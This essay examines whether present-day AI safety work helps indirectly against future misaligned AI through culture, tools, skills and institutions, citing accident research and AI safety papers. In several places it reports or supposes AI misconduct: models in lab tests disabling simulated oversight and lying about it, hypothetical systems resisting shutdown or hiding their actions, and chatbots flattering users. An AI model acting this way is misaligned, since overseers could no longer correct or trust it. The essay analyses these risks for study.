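# Indirect benefits of near-term AI safety work: culture, tools, skills and institutions

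## What does it mean for near-term safety work to help indirectly?

AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from AI systems that people already use, such as chatbots and self-driving cars, and from more capable systems that nobody has built yet. Much of their work is on existing systems. Some researchers think this work also reduces the danger from future AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Even where it does nothing to correct those goals, they argue, it helps by producing careful organisations, working tools, trained people and capable regulators. Others think this is mostly wishful thinking.

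### Misalignment and near-term safety work

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, possibly while appearing to behave well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, but during training it behaved exactly like an agent that had learned to collect coins.

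In a test like that, the mistake does no harm. The worry is that a far more capable AI system could acquire a wrong goal in the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe how such a system could then give false information, hide its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing that goal. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is to lead to a loss of human control.

Near-term safety work is research, engineering or policy aimed at failures and harms of AI systems that exist now. One example is making a model refuse dangerous requests. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because evaluations (structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do) could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Another example is reducing flattery. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains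 a model towards outputs that people rate highly. People often like to hear that they are right, so a model can learn to agree with a user who is wrong. This is dangerous for some users, and Bengio and colleagues cite early research suggesting that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking. A third example is incident reporting, which lets users, staff or companies record what went wrong so that others can learn from it.

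### Direct and indirect help

Direct help is a method that prevents misalignment. For the coin-collecting agent, it could be as simple as moving the coin around during training, so that only an agent that goes after the coin succeeds. Safety work helps indirectly when it reduces the risk from misaligned systems through people, tools, habits or institutions, rather than by fixing misalignment itself.

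One project can help both directly and indirectly. If a method that stops a model from flattering users also kept a much stronger model honest with its overseers, that would be direct help. If the method failed on the stronger model, the engineers would still have learned something about how training on human ratings goes wrong. The argument for indirect benefits is about gains like this, which remain even when the method itself doesn't transfer.

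People who think near-term safety work helps indirectly point to four routes: safety culture, tools, people and their skills, and institutions. Safety culture is the shared attitudes and habits that decide how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) made an early version of the claim about culture, arguing that work on both immediate and longer-term problems gains from a research community that cares about social impact and acts early on risks. Institutions include outside evaluators, which are independent of the developer and test its models or examine its safety practices. They also include public bodies, whose regulatory capacity is the staff, legal powers, access and technical skill that let them oversee AI. All four routes depend on transfer, the degree to which something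 built for present systems still works on more capable or misaligned ones.

Incident reporting involves all of them. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced that it would work with Florida's state agencies on a statewide form for reporting harms from AI companion apps, which are chatbots that offer emotional companionship. A form like this might bring in a complaint that a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking prescribed medicine, and the company behind the chatbot might have to respond.

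Someone at the company must first decide whether to treat the complaint as a nuisance or as evidence. If managers thank the engineer who traces the fault, and hold back an update until it is fixed, other staff learn that bad news is welcome. This is how near-term work can help through culture, since the same staff might later speak up about a strange result from a much more powerful model, even when doing so would hold up a launch.

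To trace the fault, the engineers need stored conversations, a way to search them for similar cases and an agreed severity scale. They may also turn the complaint into a new evaluation, so that the next model faces the same situation before release. Some of these tools would be useful for any system that leaves a record of what it did. The investigators get better at tracing one bad conversation back to a fault in the training, and they take that skill with them when they move to another company or into government. As for institutions, the state agency needs people who can read the complaints and a legal right to see the company's records. Once it has both, it may be able to use them to investigate failures unrelated to medicine.

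The example also has a weakness, because a report depends on someone noticing a problem. The user who received bad medical advice has the conversation on a phone, where a worried relative can find it. A misaligned system that hides its conduct may leave nobody with anything to report. The form does not help then, and the benefit has to come from the habits, records, skills and legal powers that grew up around it. Researchers who study industrial accidents would call these contributing factors, meaning conditions that make an accident more or less likely without being its single cause.

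### The split between near-term and long-term concerns

The division into near-term and long-term problems took hold in the mid-2010s. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out an agenda that was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Their short-term priorities included unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The long-term priorities concerned systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

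Short-term and long-term safety research overlapped from the start. Russell and colleagues discuss verification, which means proving that a system has certain formal properties, under both headings, and their long-term discussion of it begins by "reprising the themes of short-term research". The short-term half also contains a simple case of misalignment caused by a badly specified goal. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again.

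Elsewhere, people treated the two sets of concerns as rival causes. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that many AI researchers resented the attention going to superintelligence, and quoted Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, calling it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Two years later, Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they reconcile. Krakovna denied that the two competed for much, arguing that donors who cared about advanced AI would not have paid for unrelated present-day work anyway, and that the two fields tended to attract different people. Krakovna did see competition for media attention, but was willing to let current problems have nearly all of it. This described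 a very small field in 2018, so it is weak evidence about competition for money and talent now.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived disconnect between near- and long-term issues "a mistake". They argued that people who worry about the long term should look to present work, because the research directions, policies and collaborations that form around today's issues could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on present harms could in turn use the first group's forecasting and contingency planning. The first half of that argument outlines the case for indirect benefits, giving a reason to expect an effect but no estimate of its size.

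In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) criticized the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for conflating four separate dimensions, each of them a matter of degree. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the chatbot example.

| Dimension | Near-term end | Long-term end | Chatbot incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI systems that exist now | Much more advanced systems | Existing systems |
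| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further in the future | Immediate for the user, possibly lasting for the regulator |
| Certainty | Effects that are fairly well understood | Uncertain, speculative effects | Fairly well understood |
| Extremity | Effects on any scale | Priority for very large effects | Any scale, from one user upwards |

"Near-term" is imprecise because writers switch from one definition to another without saying so. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage, which defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. An issue can easily be both near-term and long-term. Biased algorithms in use today, for example, might entrench inequality for generations, so they don't fit neatly into either category.

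The labels also hide what people disagree about. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was not an existential threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticizing, had never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real dispute was over whether work on the problem today is important and likely to make progress. They trace much of the wider disagreement to a tension between certainty and extremity, with some researchers preferring to work on harms they can observe and others on harms that would be enormous if they happened.

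Distinguishing capabilities from impacts helps explain indirect benefits. Near-term safety work is near-term only in the capabilities it addresses, the first row of the table. Its defenders claim that work on existing systems has effects that matter years later, when the systems are different.

New labels have not settled how to divide AI safety work. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an essay on AI policy in Africa, separates "proximate" from "structural" safety but adds that weaknesses in the first can increase risks in the second. The meaning of "AI safety" is also disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a "Catastrophic Conception", the view that the field exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harms from future systems. Much near-term work would hardly count as safety work under that definition. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues against it based on a literature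 review that found a vast array of safety research on practical problems with current systems.

The AI safety and AI ethics research communities remain far apart, at least in their publications. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how far they engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. That figure may overstate the divide, since a narrow technical paper may have no reason to mention the other field. Only 32 papers were classed as openly hostile. Neither count shows whether tools and habits pass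 from present problems to later ones, because safety researchers themselves do much of the work on current systems.

### When present-day solutions generalise

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives a careful early account of how near-term safety relates to existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction. Critch and Krueger argue that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to pose an existential risk. Those systems did raise ordinary safety problems, such as the danger that a self-driving car poses to individual lives, and they argue that some solutions might matter for existential safety later. They also argue that problems few people would class as safety, such as fairness and accountability, could become matters of existential safety once AI has a much larger influence on the world.

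The first claim is now the most dated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, but they also described laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

The second claim bears on indirect benefits, but also on indirect harms. A solution that generalises to more powerful systems improves existential safety, but one that works today and fails later can produce "a false sense of security", which Critch and Krueger count as a cause of later danger. Their example is the off switch. Turning off a malfunctioning machine is a fine policy for simple machines, but not when food distribution depends on the system or when the system can act to prevent the shutdown. After years of successful shutdowns, an organisation might be slow to notice that the policy no longer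 works.

Critch and Krueger also separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. A breakthrough in getting one AI system to serve one person well helps later research, but it may also lead companies to release many such systems before anyone understands how they will interact with each other and with many different people. Making chatbots safer raises a smaller version of the same problem, since a better-behaved product is easier to sell and deploy more widely.

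In a later essay, Critch rated research areas out of ten for their helpfulness to existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. Research on keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which the coin-collecting agent failed to be, got 1. Fairness in machine learning got 6, and accountability got 8. The ranking reflects how research can influence institutions. Governments rarely demand what seems technically impossible, so companies can dismiss demands for fair or accountable AI as long as nobody knows how to meet them. When researchers show that these demands can be met, companies lose that excuse and governments can more easily ask for more. Critch also scored each area separately for how much a researcher learns by working in it, which comes close to treating skills as a benefit in their own right.

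### The two positions

Defenders of near-term safety work say that nobody will handle misaligned systems well without practice. Organisations that have never delayed a product over a small harm are unlikely to delay one over a large harm, and a regulator cannot hire and train its staff during an emergency. Present failures are frequent and visible enough to learn from. People who doubt the long-term danger can also accept a version of this argument. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but says researchers can help reduce whatever risk there is by working on tangible present problems, without making extinction a global priority.

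Sceptics mostly grant that the work is good for today's users. They doubt that its benefits carry over to advanced AI, because practice on visible failures may be poor preparation for a system that conceals its own. They also think the work can do harm. It can create false assurance, which is confidence in a system's safety that the evidence does not support. It can have a capabilities externality, meaning that safety work also increases a model's general ability. And it lends itself to safetywashing, which is presenting work as a contribution to AI safety when it adds little or nothing to safety, and this can divert money and attention meant for the risks of advanced AI. Sceptics therefore think that anyone who counts near-term work as preparation for misaligned systems should have to show that it is.

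## Why might work that fixes no misaligned system still lower the risk?

How much defenders of near-term work have to show depends on what counts as a cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, reject the view that a project reduces the risk from advanced AI only if a short causal path leads from the project to a prevented catastrophe. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which they define as a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.) Most near-term work would fail that test. They draw on the study of accidents in dangerous industries, where many engineers no longer look for a single root cause.

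### Accidents with many causes

The US Air Force learned this from its Atlas F missiles. Four of the 71 missiles blew up in their silos during testing within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) recounts that the air force had typically blamed accidents on pilot error, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management. Each engineer had been responsible for the reliability of one component, and many problems arose where the components met.

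An accident can happen even when every part works. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs and software that shut off the descent engines on landing. Both met their specifications, but the software treated a signal from the legs as a landing and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still descending, which more reliable sensors would not have prevented.

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this way of thinking to AI. The contributing factors they list include the size of a company's safety team and the computing power it gets, whether the field rewards people for improving safety, how prudent the leaders are, and pressure from deadlines and competitors. Another is alarm fatigue, when operators see so many warnings that they start to ignore them. They also cite Leveson, who thinks improving safety culture would do more than anything else to prevent accidents.

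Accidents in complex systems come from several conditions acting together, and many of those conditions lie outside the part that finally fails. Improving one of them makes accidents less likely, even if nobody can later name the accident it prevented. AI companies and the research field around them are complex systems too, so a rule that every project must link directly to a particular failure would leave out some useful AI safety work.

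Doctors often cannot say that cigarettes caused a particular patient's cancer, but they know that fewer people would get cancer if fewer people smoked. They know this from records of very large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody has comparable records of many civilisations that built advanced AI, some with careful companies and some without. People who apply the same reasoning to AI accept this, and rely instead on factors that have mattered across many other dangerous industries.

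That evidence is weaker, and the argument is easy to abuse. Researchers can link almost any machine learning paper to some contributing factor if they describe the paper loosely enough. Indirect causes exist, but that does not show that a given project is one of them or that its effect is large enough to matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika do offer a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, to make researchers spell out what their work contributes.

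Complexity is also a reason to expect indirect harm. Hendrycks (2024) writes in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. A project that can help in unforeseeable ways can also do unforeseeable harm.

Lessons from missiles may also not apply to a catastrophe that happens only once, since engineers who lost four Atlas Fs could study the wreckage and change the design. But according to Leveson's history, missile and space engineers kept adopting unproven technology with few chances to test it, so they developed system safety to work out hazards in advance. Commercial aviation, by contrast, introduced new technology slowly and learned from long experience. This history only partly answers the doubt, because the engineers never had to deal with a missile that hid its faults, as a misaligned AI system might.

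### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika break down the risk from any one hazard like this:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The multiplication signs only indicate that the terms interact, so the equation can't be used to calculate a probability. It is mainly useful for sorting safety measures by which term they change.

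| Term | At a chemical plant | On the road | AI research that reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Use less dangerous chemicals | Drive more slowly | Alignment, which tries to make the AI system itself less dangerous |
| Exposure | Build far from populated areas | Choose less dangerous roads | Monitoring, which looks for misuse, hidden functions and unexpected goals |
| Vulnerability | Give workers protective clothing | Wear a seatbelt | Robustness, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations |

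A fourth research area, systemic safety, deals with the organisations and society around the AI system, and can reduce all three terms. Much of what near-term work leaves behind falls under systemic safety or monitoring. Suppose a company's investigators notice something odd about a misaligned model and stop its release. The model is as dangerous as before, so the hazard has not changed, but the risk is lower because far fewer people come into contact with it.

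If the terms multiplied, halving exposure would halve the risk, and halving vulnerability as well would cut it to a quarter. Each improvement would also matter less as the others succeeded. For example, good monitoring is most useful when alignment has gone badly, and a perfect solution to alignment would make much of it unnecessary.

Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the equation by dividing by the ability to cope, meaning to recover from an accident. If humans lose control of a powerful AI system, they write, this ability may be zero, which makes the risk infinite. Taken literally, the extension undermines their case, because halving the exposure would still leave an infinite risk. The equation makes more sense as a guide to the period before humans lose control, when partial measures can still affect whether they do.

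The authors also express the value of small improvements by measuring reliability in "nines", using the formula k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. If the chance of an existential catastrophe stayed constant over time, an extra nine would make civilisation last ten times as long on average, so they see no steep drop in the value of further work. A constant chance is a strong assumption. If the danger is confined to a short period, an extra nine still removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk in that period, but the absolute reduction shrinks as the remaining risk does.

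The driving and chemical examples also leave out intent. Hendrycks and Mazeika reserve the word "threat" for a hazard that intends to exploit a vulnerability, and a misaligned system that makes plans would be a threat in this sense. Partial improvements are worth less against such a system than against an accidental hazard, because the system can search for the gaps that remain.

### Anomaly detection and long-term strategy

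Researchers cannot test anything on AI systems that do not exist. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare these researchers to someone saving for retirement, who can improve the distant future without knowing its details. They suggest several strategies and illustrate them with anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything a model has encountered before. A self-driving car could use it to slow down when the road ahead looks unlike anything in its training data.

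A detector has fairly clear immediate benefits. It can reveal new kinds of failure and trigger a fail-safe, a feature that lets a system fail without doing much damage. It also adds a layer of protection when other measures miss something. A more accurate detector raises fewer false alarms, so operators are more likely to take the real ones seriously.

The authors' first long-term aim is to improve the field's understanding and safety culture. Anomaly detection helps because researchers can measure it. A good benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing methods, turns a vague worry about surprises into a problem that many laboratories can work on. It also gets researchers used to thinking about rare events. It is unclear whether these habits hold up under commercial pressure.

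Hendrycks and Mazeika also want developers to build safety in early. The designers of many early Internet protocols gave little attention to security, and Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that users still suffer the consequences. They credit early research on anomaly detection for deep learning, which began several years before their paper appeared, with producing more mature methods than would otherwise have existed.

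Making safety features cheaper and more effective is perhaps the most convincing strategy. Managers at a future AI company will weigh a safety feature's cost against its benefits. If years of research have made anomaly detectors accurate and easy to install, a company may include one even if its managers are not especially cautious. The strategy doesn't require anyone's values to change, but a cheap feature can still be useless against a misaligned system.

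Researchers can meanwhile make attacks rarer and weaker by removing vulnerabilities, since each one they remove forces attackers to spend more effort. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who have both human attackers and AI systems in mind, consider this more realistic than looking for a perfect defence. It partly answers the problem of the prisoner and the fence, since a prisoner may give up if every remaining hole is small and near a guard. But an attack that is too difficult for one AI model may be easy for its successor, so defenders have to keep making attacks harder.

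The last strategy is to have ideas ready for a crisis. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that people's actions in a crisis depend on "the ideas that are lying around". If a serious AI accident suddenly made governments willing to regulate, anomaly detection might already be simple and reliable enough to write into the rules.

That would be good if the detector worked on the systems that caused the alarm, but a government in a hurry may adopt a method just because it is available. A detector of abnormal behaviour finds little in a misaligned system that behaves normally, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say only that anomaly detection "could possibly" help detect deception in the future.

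They add that researchers should choose important, neglected problems on which they can make progress. Some near-term work is at a disadvantage by that standard because customers want reliable products, which gives companies their own reasons to pay for much of it. One more researcher may therefore change little.

### How much of safety is settled early?

Hendrycks and Mazeika support building safety in early by writing that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. They cite *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, a 1984 report that F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller wrote for the US Department of Defense, and say that it drew on several technologies.

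The number varies between works. Leveson puts it at 70–90%, names no source, and counts everything up to architectural design as early. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) gives 70–80% in its text for the early concept stage and attributes this to an estimate in the defence community, but a diagram in the same paper gives 80% and credits Frola and Miller. *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015), a set of conference slides, also gives 80%. Where these authors cite the number, they do not explain how to count a decision, or whether the choice of a bolt weighs as much as the choice of an engine. It is best understood as a rule of thumb among experienced engineers.

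Fleming and Leveson argue that safety seems expensive because engineers often consider it only after they have settled the main design. By then they can do little except add costly backup parts or excessive safety margins, whereas at the concept stage they might have removed the hazard.

Differences between AI and aircraft development weaken the comparison. An aircraft may keep the same basic structure for decades, whereas AI companies can train a new model within months, change its behaviour late in development with methods such as RLHF, and add safeguards around the finished product. Many decisions that matter for a model's safety therefore come late, and nobody has shown that three-quarters of all such decisions come early.

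Hendrycks and Mazeika also apply the number beyond what it originally described. Frola and Miller were writing about decisions early in a system's development, whereas the claim about AI concerns work early in a whole field's history. An early decision about an aircraft constrains that aircraft, but an early paper on AI safety affects later models only if developers keep using its findings.

The Internet is a closer comparison, because its early protocols lasted once millions of machines depended on them. The equivalent in AI would be conventions that many products share and companies would struggle to replace. One example might be the default permissions of AI agents. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. If that became normal while agents were still fairly weak, it could outlast any particular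 model. Training one chatbot to refuse one kind of request is much less likely to have a lasting effect.

Leveson's account of missiles and spaceflight shows how methods and skills from early safety work can transfer successfully to another dangerous technology. The Minuteman, a US missile, was the first weapon system with a formal safety programme written into its contract. Engineers developed fault trees, a method for analysing how hazards arise, to cope with such complex programmes. After a fire killed three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA set up a safety programme modelled largely on the military ones, and many of the same engineers and companies worked on it.

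As years passed without a major new crewed spacecraft to develop, NASA replaced many of its effective practices with approaches from industries that had different needs. Software also made many of the old techniques unsuitable, but engineers kept using them, with only partial success. Anyone hoping that today's AI safety work will help with later systems should expect some of it to disappear, and some to survive after it has stopped being useful.

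### The case from near-term applications

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, makes a more concrete case in a reply to Paul Christiano on the Effective Altruism Forum. Christiano had argued that AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He worried that companies would present extremely cautious and inoffensive chatbots as triumphs of alignment, and that people frustrated by them would turn against alignment itself. Casper accepts this, but denies that existential safety is separate from making present applications go well.

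He finds it very hard to imagine society handling those applications well without producing tools and policies that people could reuse when the stakes are higher. Safe self-driving cars would require progress on reliability and on handling unusual situations. Good recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, would require better ways to distinguish what people want from what they seem to want. Limiting the harm from AI weapons would require national and international laws, and dealing with discriminatory AI would require legal definitions of harm and ways for victims to seek redress.

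The recommender example is probably the strongest, since working out what people really want is close to the alignment problem. Casper also suggests that rules and bureaucracy built for present harms could later hinder risky systems, but this argument depends on auditing and slower deployment being good. He gives reasons to think that near-term work would leave something reusable, though his examples do not show how much would carry over.

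Casper also thinks that working on present problems would win allies for AI safety. He argues that some people who study current harms have become critics of the field partly because its members dismiss their work. He bases this on several recent conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt dismissed. He sees virtually no downside to the field being more popular.

A commenter on the essay did see a downside. The commenter said that the people building AI often regard near-term safety advocates as "annoying scolds", so befriending the advocates could lose the field the trust of the engineers it most needs to influence. Both sides are relying on impressions. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data suggest that the alliance has been slow to form, at least in print.

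### Drift, diversification and second-order effects

Even people who favour indirect work worry that it can lose its relevance to misalignment. A researcher might start studying reliability because of the danger from misaligned AI, then hire students who enjoy reliability problems for their own sake. Some years later the group may be chasing benchmark scores that have no bearing on that danger. The proposed remedy is for researchers and funders who care about existential risk to keep checking that the work is relevant. This brings back part of the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika rejected, because somebody must still be able to describe how a project lowers risk, even if the path is long and indirect.

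Supporters of indirect work also tend to favour spreading people and money over many approaches. They argue that if several factors multiply together, it is a mistake to put everyone on the most important one. They often compare spreading effort to buying many different shares.

Investing is a poor comparison. Investors diversify to avoid large swings in their wealth, and they will accept a lower average return to do so. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe cares only about how likely it is. Suppose one project has an even chance of cutting the risk by 2 percentage points and otherwise achieves nothing, while another is certain to cut it by 0.8 points. The first project is the better choice for preventing catastrophe because it cuts the risk by 1 point on average, even though a cautious investor might prefer the certain gain.

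Diminishing returns are a better reason to diversify. Suppose the first project's ten researchers cut the risk by 1 point on average, but five of them could have cut it by 0.8 points. If the other five could cut it by 0.5 points on a different project, splitting the group would give an average cut of 1.3 points instead of 1. But returns can also increase as more people join a project. A new field may need many people before anyone makes progress, and alignment research may reduce the risk only once it is nearly complete. Splitting the researchers could then leave two unfinished projects.

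Diversification also lets people learn which approaches work. These advantages favour near-term work only when an extra person would achieve more there than elsewhere.

People also disagree about how far to trust second-order effects. The first-order effect of a job in AI policy is the policy that results. Its second-order effects include the person's new skills and contacts, and any change in what other people consider normal. Some people in AI policy took jobs that looked like contributions to AI safety, and defended them as ways to build the field or gain influence. They have since come to distrust that reasoning. They compare such work to a ban on plastic straws, which lets people feel that they have done something about climate change. They think everyone should be very sceptical of work whose first-order effects are unpromising.

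Defenders of near-term work reply that second-order effects are often very large. In 2022 they could cite a billionaire who contributed indirectly, by starting a cryptocurrency exchange and then funding AI safety research. That example became weaker in November of that year, when the exchange, FTX, went bankrupt and the grants stopped. Defenders have a better answer to the comparison with straws, which is that nobody can do for AI policy the simple calculation that shows straws are a tiny part of the climate problem.

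The sceptics don't deny that second-order effects exist, so the disagreement is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. First-order results offer a useful check. If engineers try to stop a chatbot from flattering its users, they can find out whether they succeeded, and the skills and tools that come out of a success are more likely to be good. Near-term work that clearly helps present users is therefore a safer bet than work justified only by its second-order effects.

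### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a company builds up a team of investigators with their own tools and records. If these were fully useful at the critical moment, they would cut the risk by a tenth, or 1 percentage point. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

The asset is unlikely to be fully useful. People leave and tools fall out of use, so suppose that half of it survives until the company needs it. Of that half, suppose that 40% transfers to misaligned systems. Finally, suppose that someone would have built half of this anyway, for commercial reasons or because a law required it. The gain is then:

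1 percentage point × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points

Suppose the work lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. In a thousand worlds like this one, there would be 99 catastrophes instead of 100. On Hendrycks and Mazeika's scale, reliability would rise from 1 nine to about 1.004 nines. Because the danger is so large, even this small improvement could be worth a lot of money.

The result is very sensitive to the three fractions. If each were 80%, the gain would be about 0.5 points, but if each were 20%, it would be 0.008 points, or 64 times smaller. Two people who differ moderately on each fraction can therefore disagree strongly about whether the work is worth doing as preparation for misaligned AI.

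The calculation should also include harm. If the investigators' presence makes managers too confident and this raises the risk from 10% to 10.1%, it cancels the whole benefit. Like the benefit, the harm should count only if it would not have happened without the project. But the harm does not depend on transfer in the same way, because managers may go on trusting the team after its methods have stopped working.

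Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work would create a false sense of safety and lead companies to release models earlier. They answered in 2022 that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, some having no safety research team, and that the field should guard against false security in the future. The leading developers now have safety teams and publish the results of their safety tests, so the field should now guard against it.

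## Does everyday safety practice build a culture that holds under pressure?

Defenders of near-term safety work hope that a company that takes small failures seriously every week will also take a large one seriously, even when a launch is days away and a rival is ahead. Other dangerous industries have decades of experience with this idea, and the results are mixed.

### Where the idea of safety culture comes from

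The term "safety culture" dates from the Chernobyl disaster. In April 1986, a reactor at the Soviet nuclear plant exploded during a test for which operators had disabled several safety systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a report later that year in which its safety advisers used the term, mainly to explain what the operators had done. In 1991 the advisers defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that give safety issues the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority".

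A year later they revised their account of the accident to put more weight on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly speed up the reaction when operators inserted them. They also faulted the safety culture among the Soviet designers, managers and regulators, not just in the control room. The equivalent for an AI company would be to ask who designed a test and who set the deadline, as well as which engineer ignored the strange result.

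*Affirmative safety*, a 2024 proposal for regulating high-risk AI, lists what the IAEA's reviewers look for when they visit a nuclear facility, including leaders' commitment, training, how staff report risks and how much money goes to safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds another test, whether staff see safety as a key objective or as a constraint on their work. This test is harder to apply from outside, because visitors can read a company's rules but cannot easily find out what people would do if the rules got in the way.

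The argument for indirect benefits depends on everyday safety practice being able to build a safety culture. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter on commercial aviation, supports this in theory, saying that an organisation's culture affects how well it manages safety and that the routines of managing safety can in turn improve the culture. If that is right, investigating chatbot complaints could make a company more careful in general. But staff can also learn to fill in the forms without thinking any further about safety.

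### High-reliability theory and normal accidents theory

Researchers were arguing before Chernobyl about whether any organisation could run some technologies safely. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how contradictory instrument readings left the operators unable to work out what was happening inside the reactor. Their training had covered expected faults but not this combination.

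The sociologist Charles Perrow responded with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in systems with both complex interaction and tight coupling. In such systems, faults in separate parts combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. As Critch and Krueger note, Perrow blamed some other disasters on serious management failures that the technology had not made inevitable.

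Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others, partly in reaction to Perrow, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, including nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. Dietterich (2018) brought their findings to AI researchers in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. People in these high-reliability organisations keep worrying about failure even when things are going well, distrust simple explanations and watch daily operations closely. They also practise improvising, and in an emergency they let whoever knows most take charge.

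Perrow thought organisations faced a dilemma. Tight coupling calls for central control, because everyone must act quickly and in step, but complex interactions call for people on the spot to use their own judgement. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the answer from high-reliability theory. The organisation leaves decisions to people on the spot but centralises its culture, so that they all work towards the same goals. In this theory, that shared culture allows a navy to let a junior sailor stop flights from an aircraft carrier.

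The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour high-reliability theory, but Sagan found many close calls, including one in which a safety measure created a new danger. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed aircraft, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

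A good safety record does not prove that an organisation's culture will hold under pressure, because rare accidents can take a long time to happen. An organisation with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has a 74% chance of avoiding one for thirty years (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). Most such organisations would look highly reliable, and their staff would probably believe they were.

High-reliability theory predicts that an AI company whose engineers investigate small anomalies and have the power to halt a release will have fewer serious accidents than one whose engineers do not. But the theory is based on studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers, which allowed only "a limited degree of trial-and-error learning", according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, whereas AI companies develop models largely by trial and error. AI companies may also replace their main product several times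 a year, while a carrier's crew works on much the same ship for decades.

Perrow's normal accidents theory predicts serious accidents even at careful companies, especially once many AI agents interact at high speed. Extra safeguards can make this worse by adding interactions, so his followers would prefer to simplify the system, slow it down or not build it. But a company can usually pause a training run or postpone a release, which leaves time for an engineer to object and a manager to listen. An agent with access to live computer systems can do damage in minutes, so culture should help more with decisions about what to train and release than with stopping an agent that is already misbehaving.

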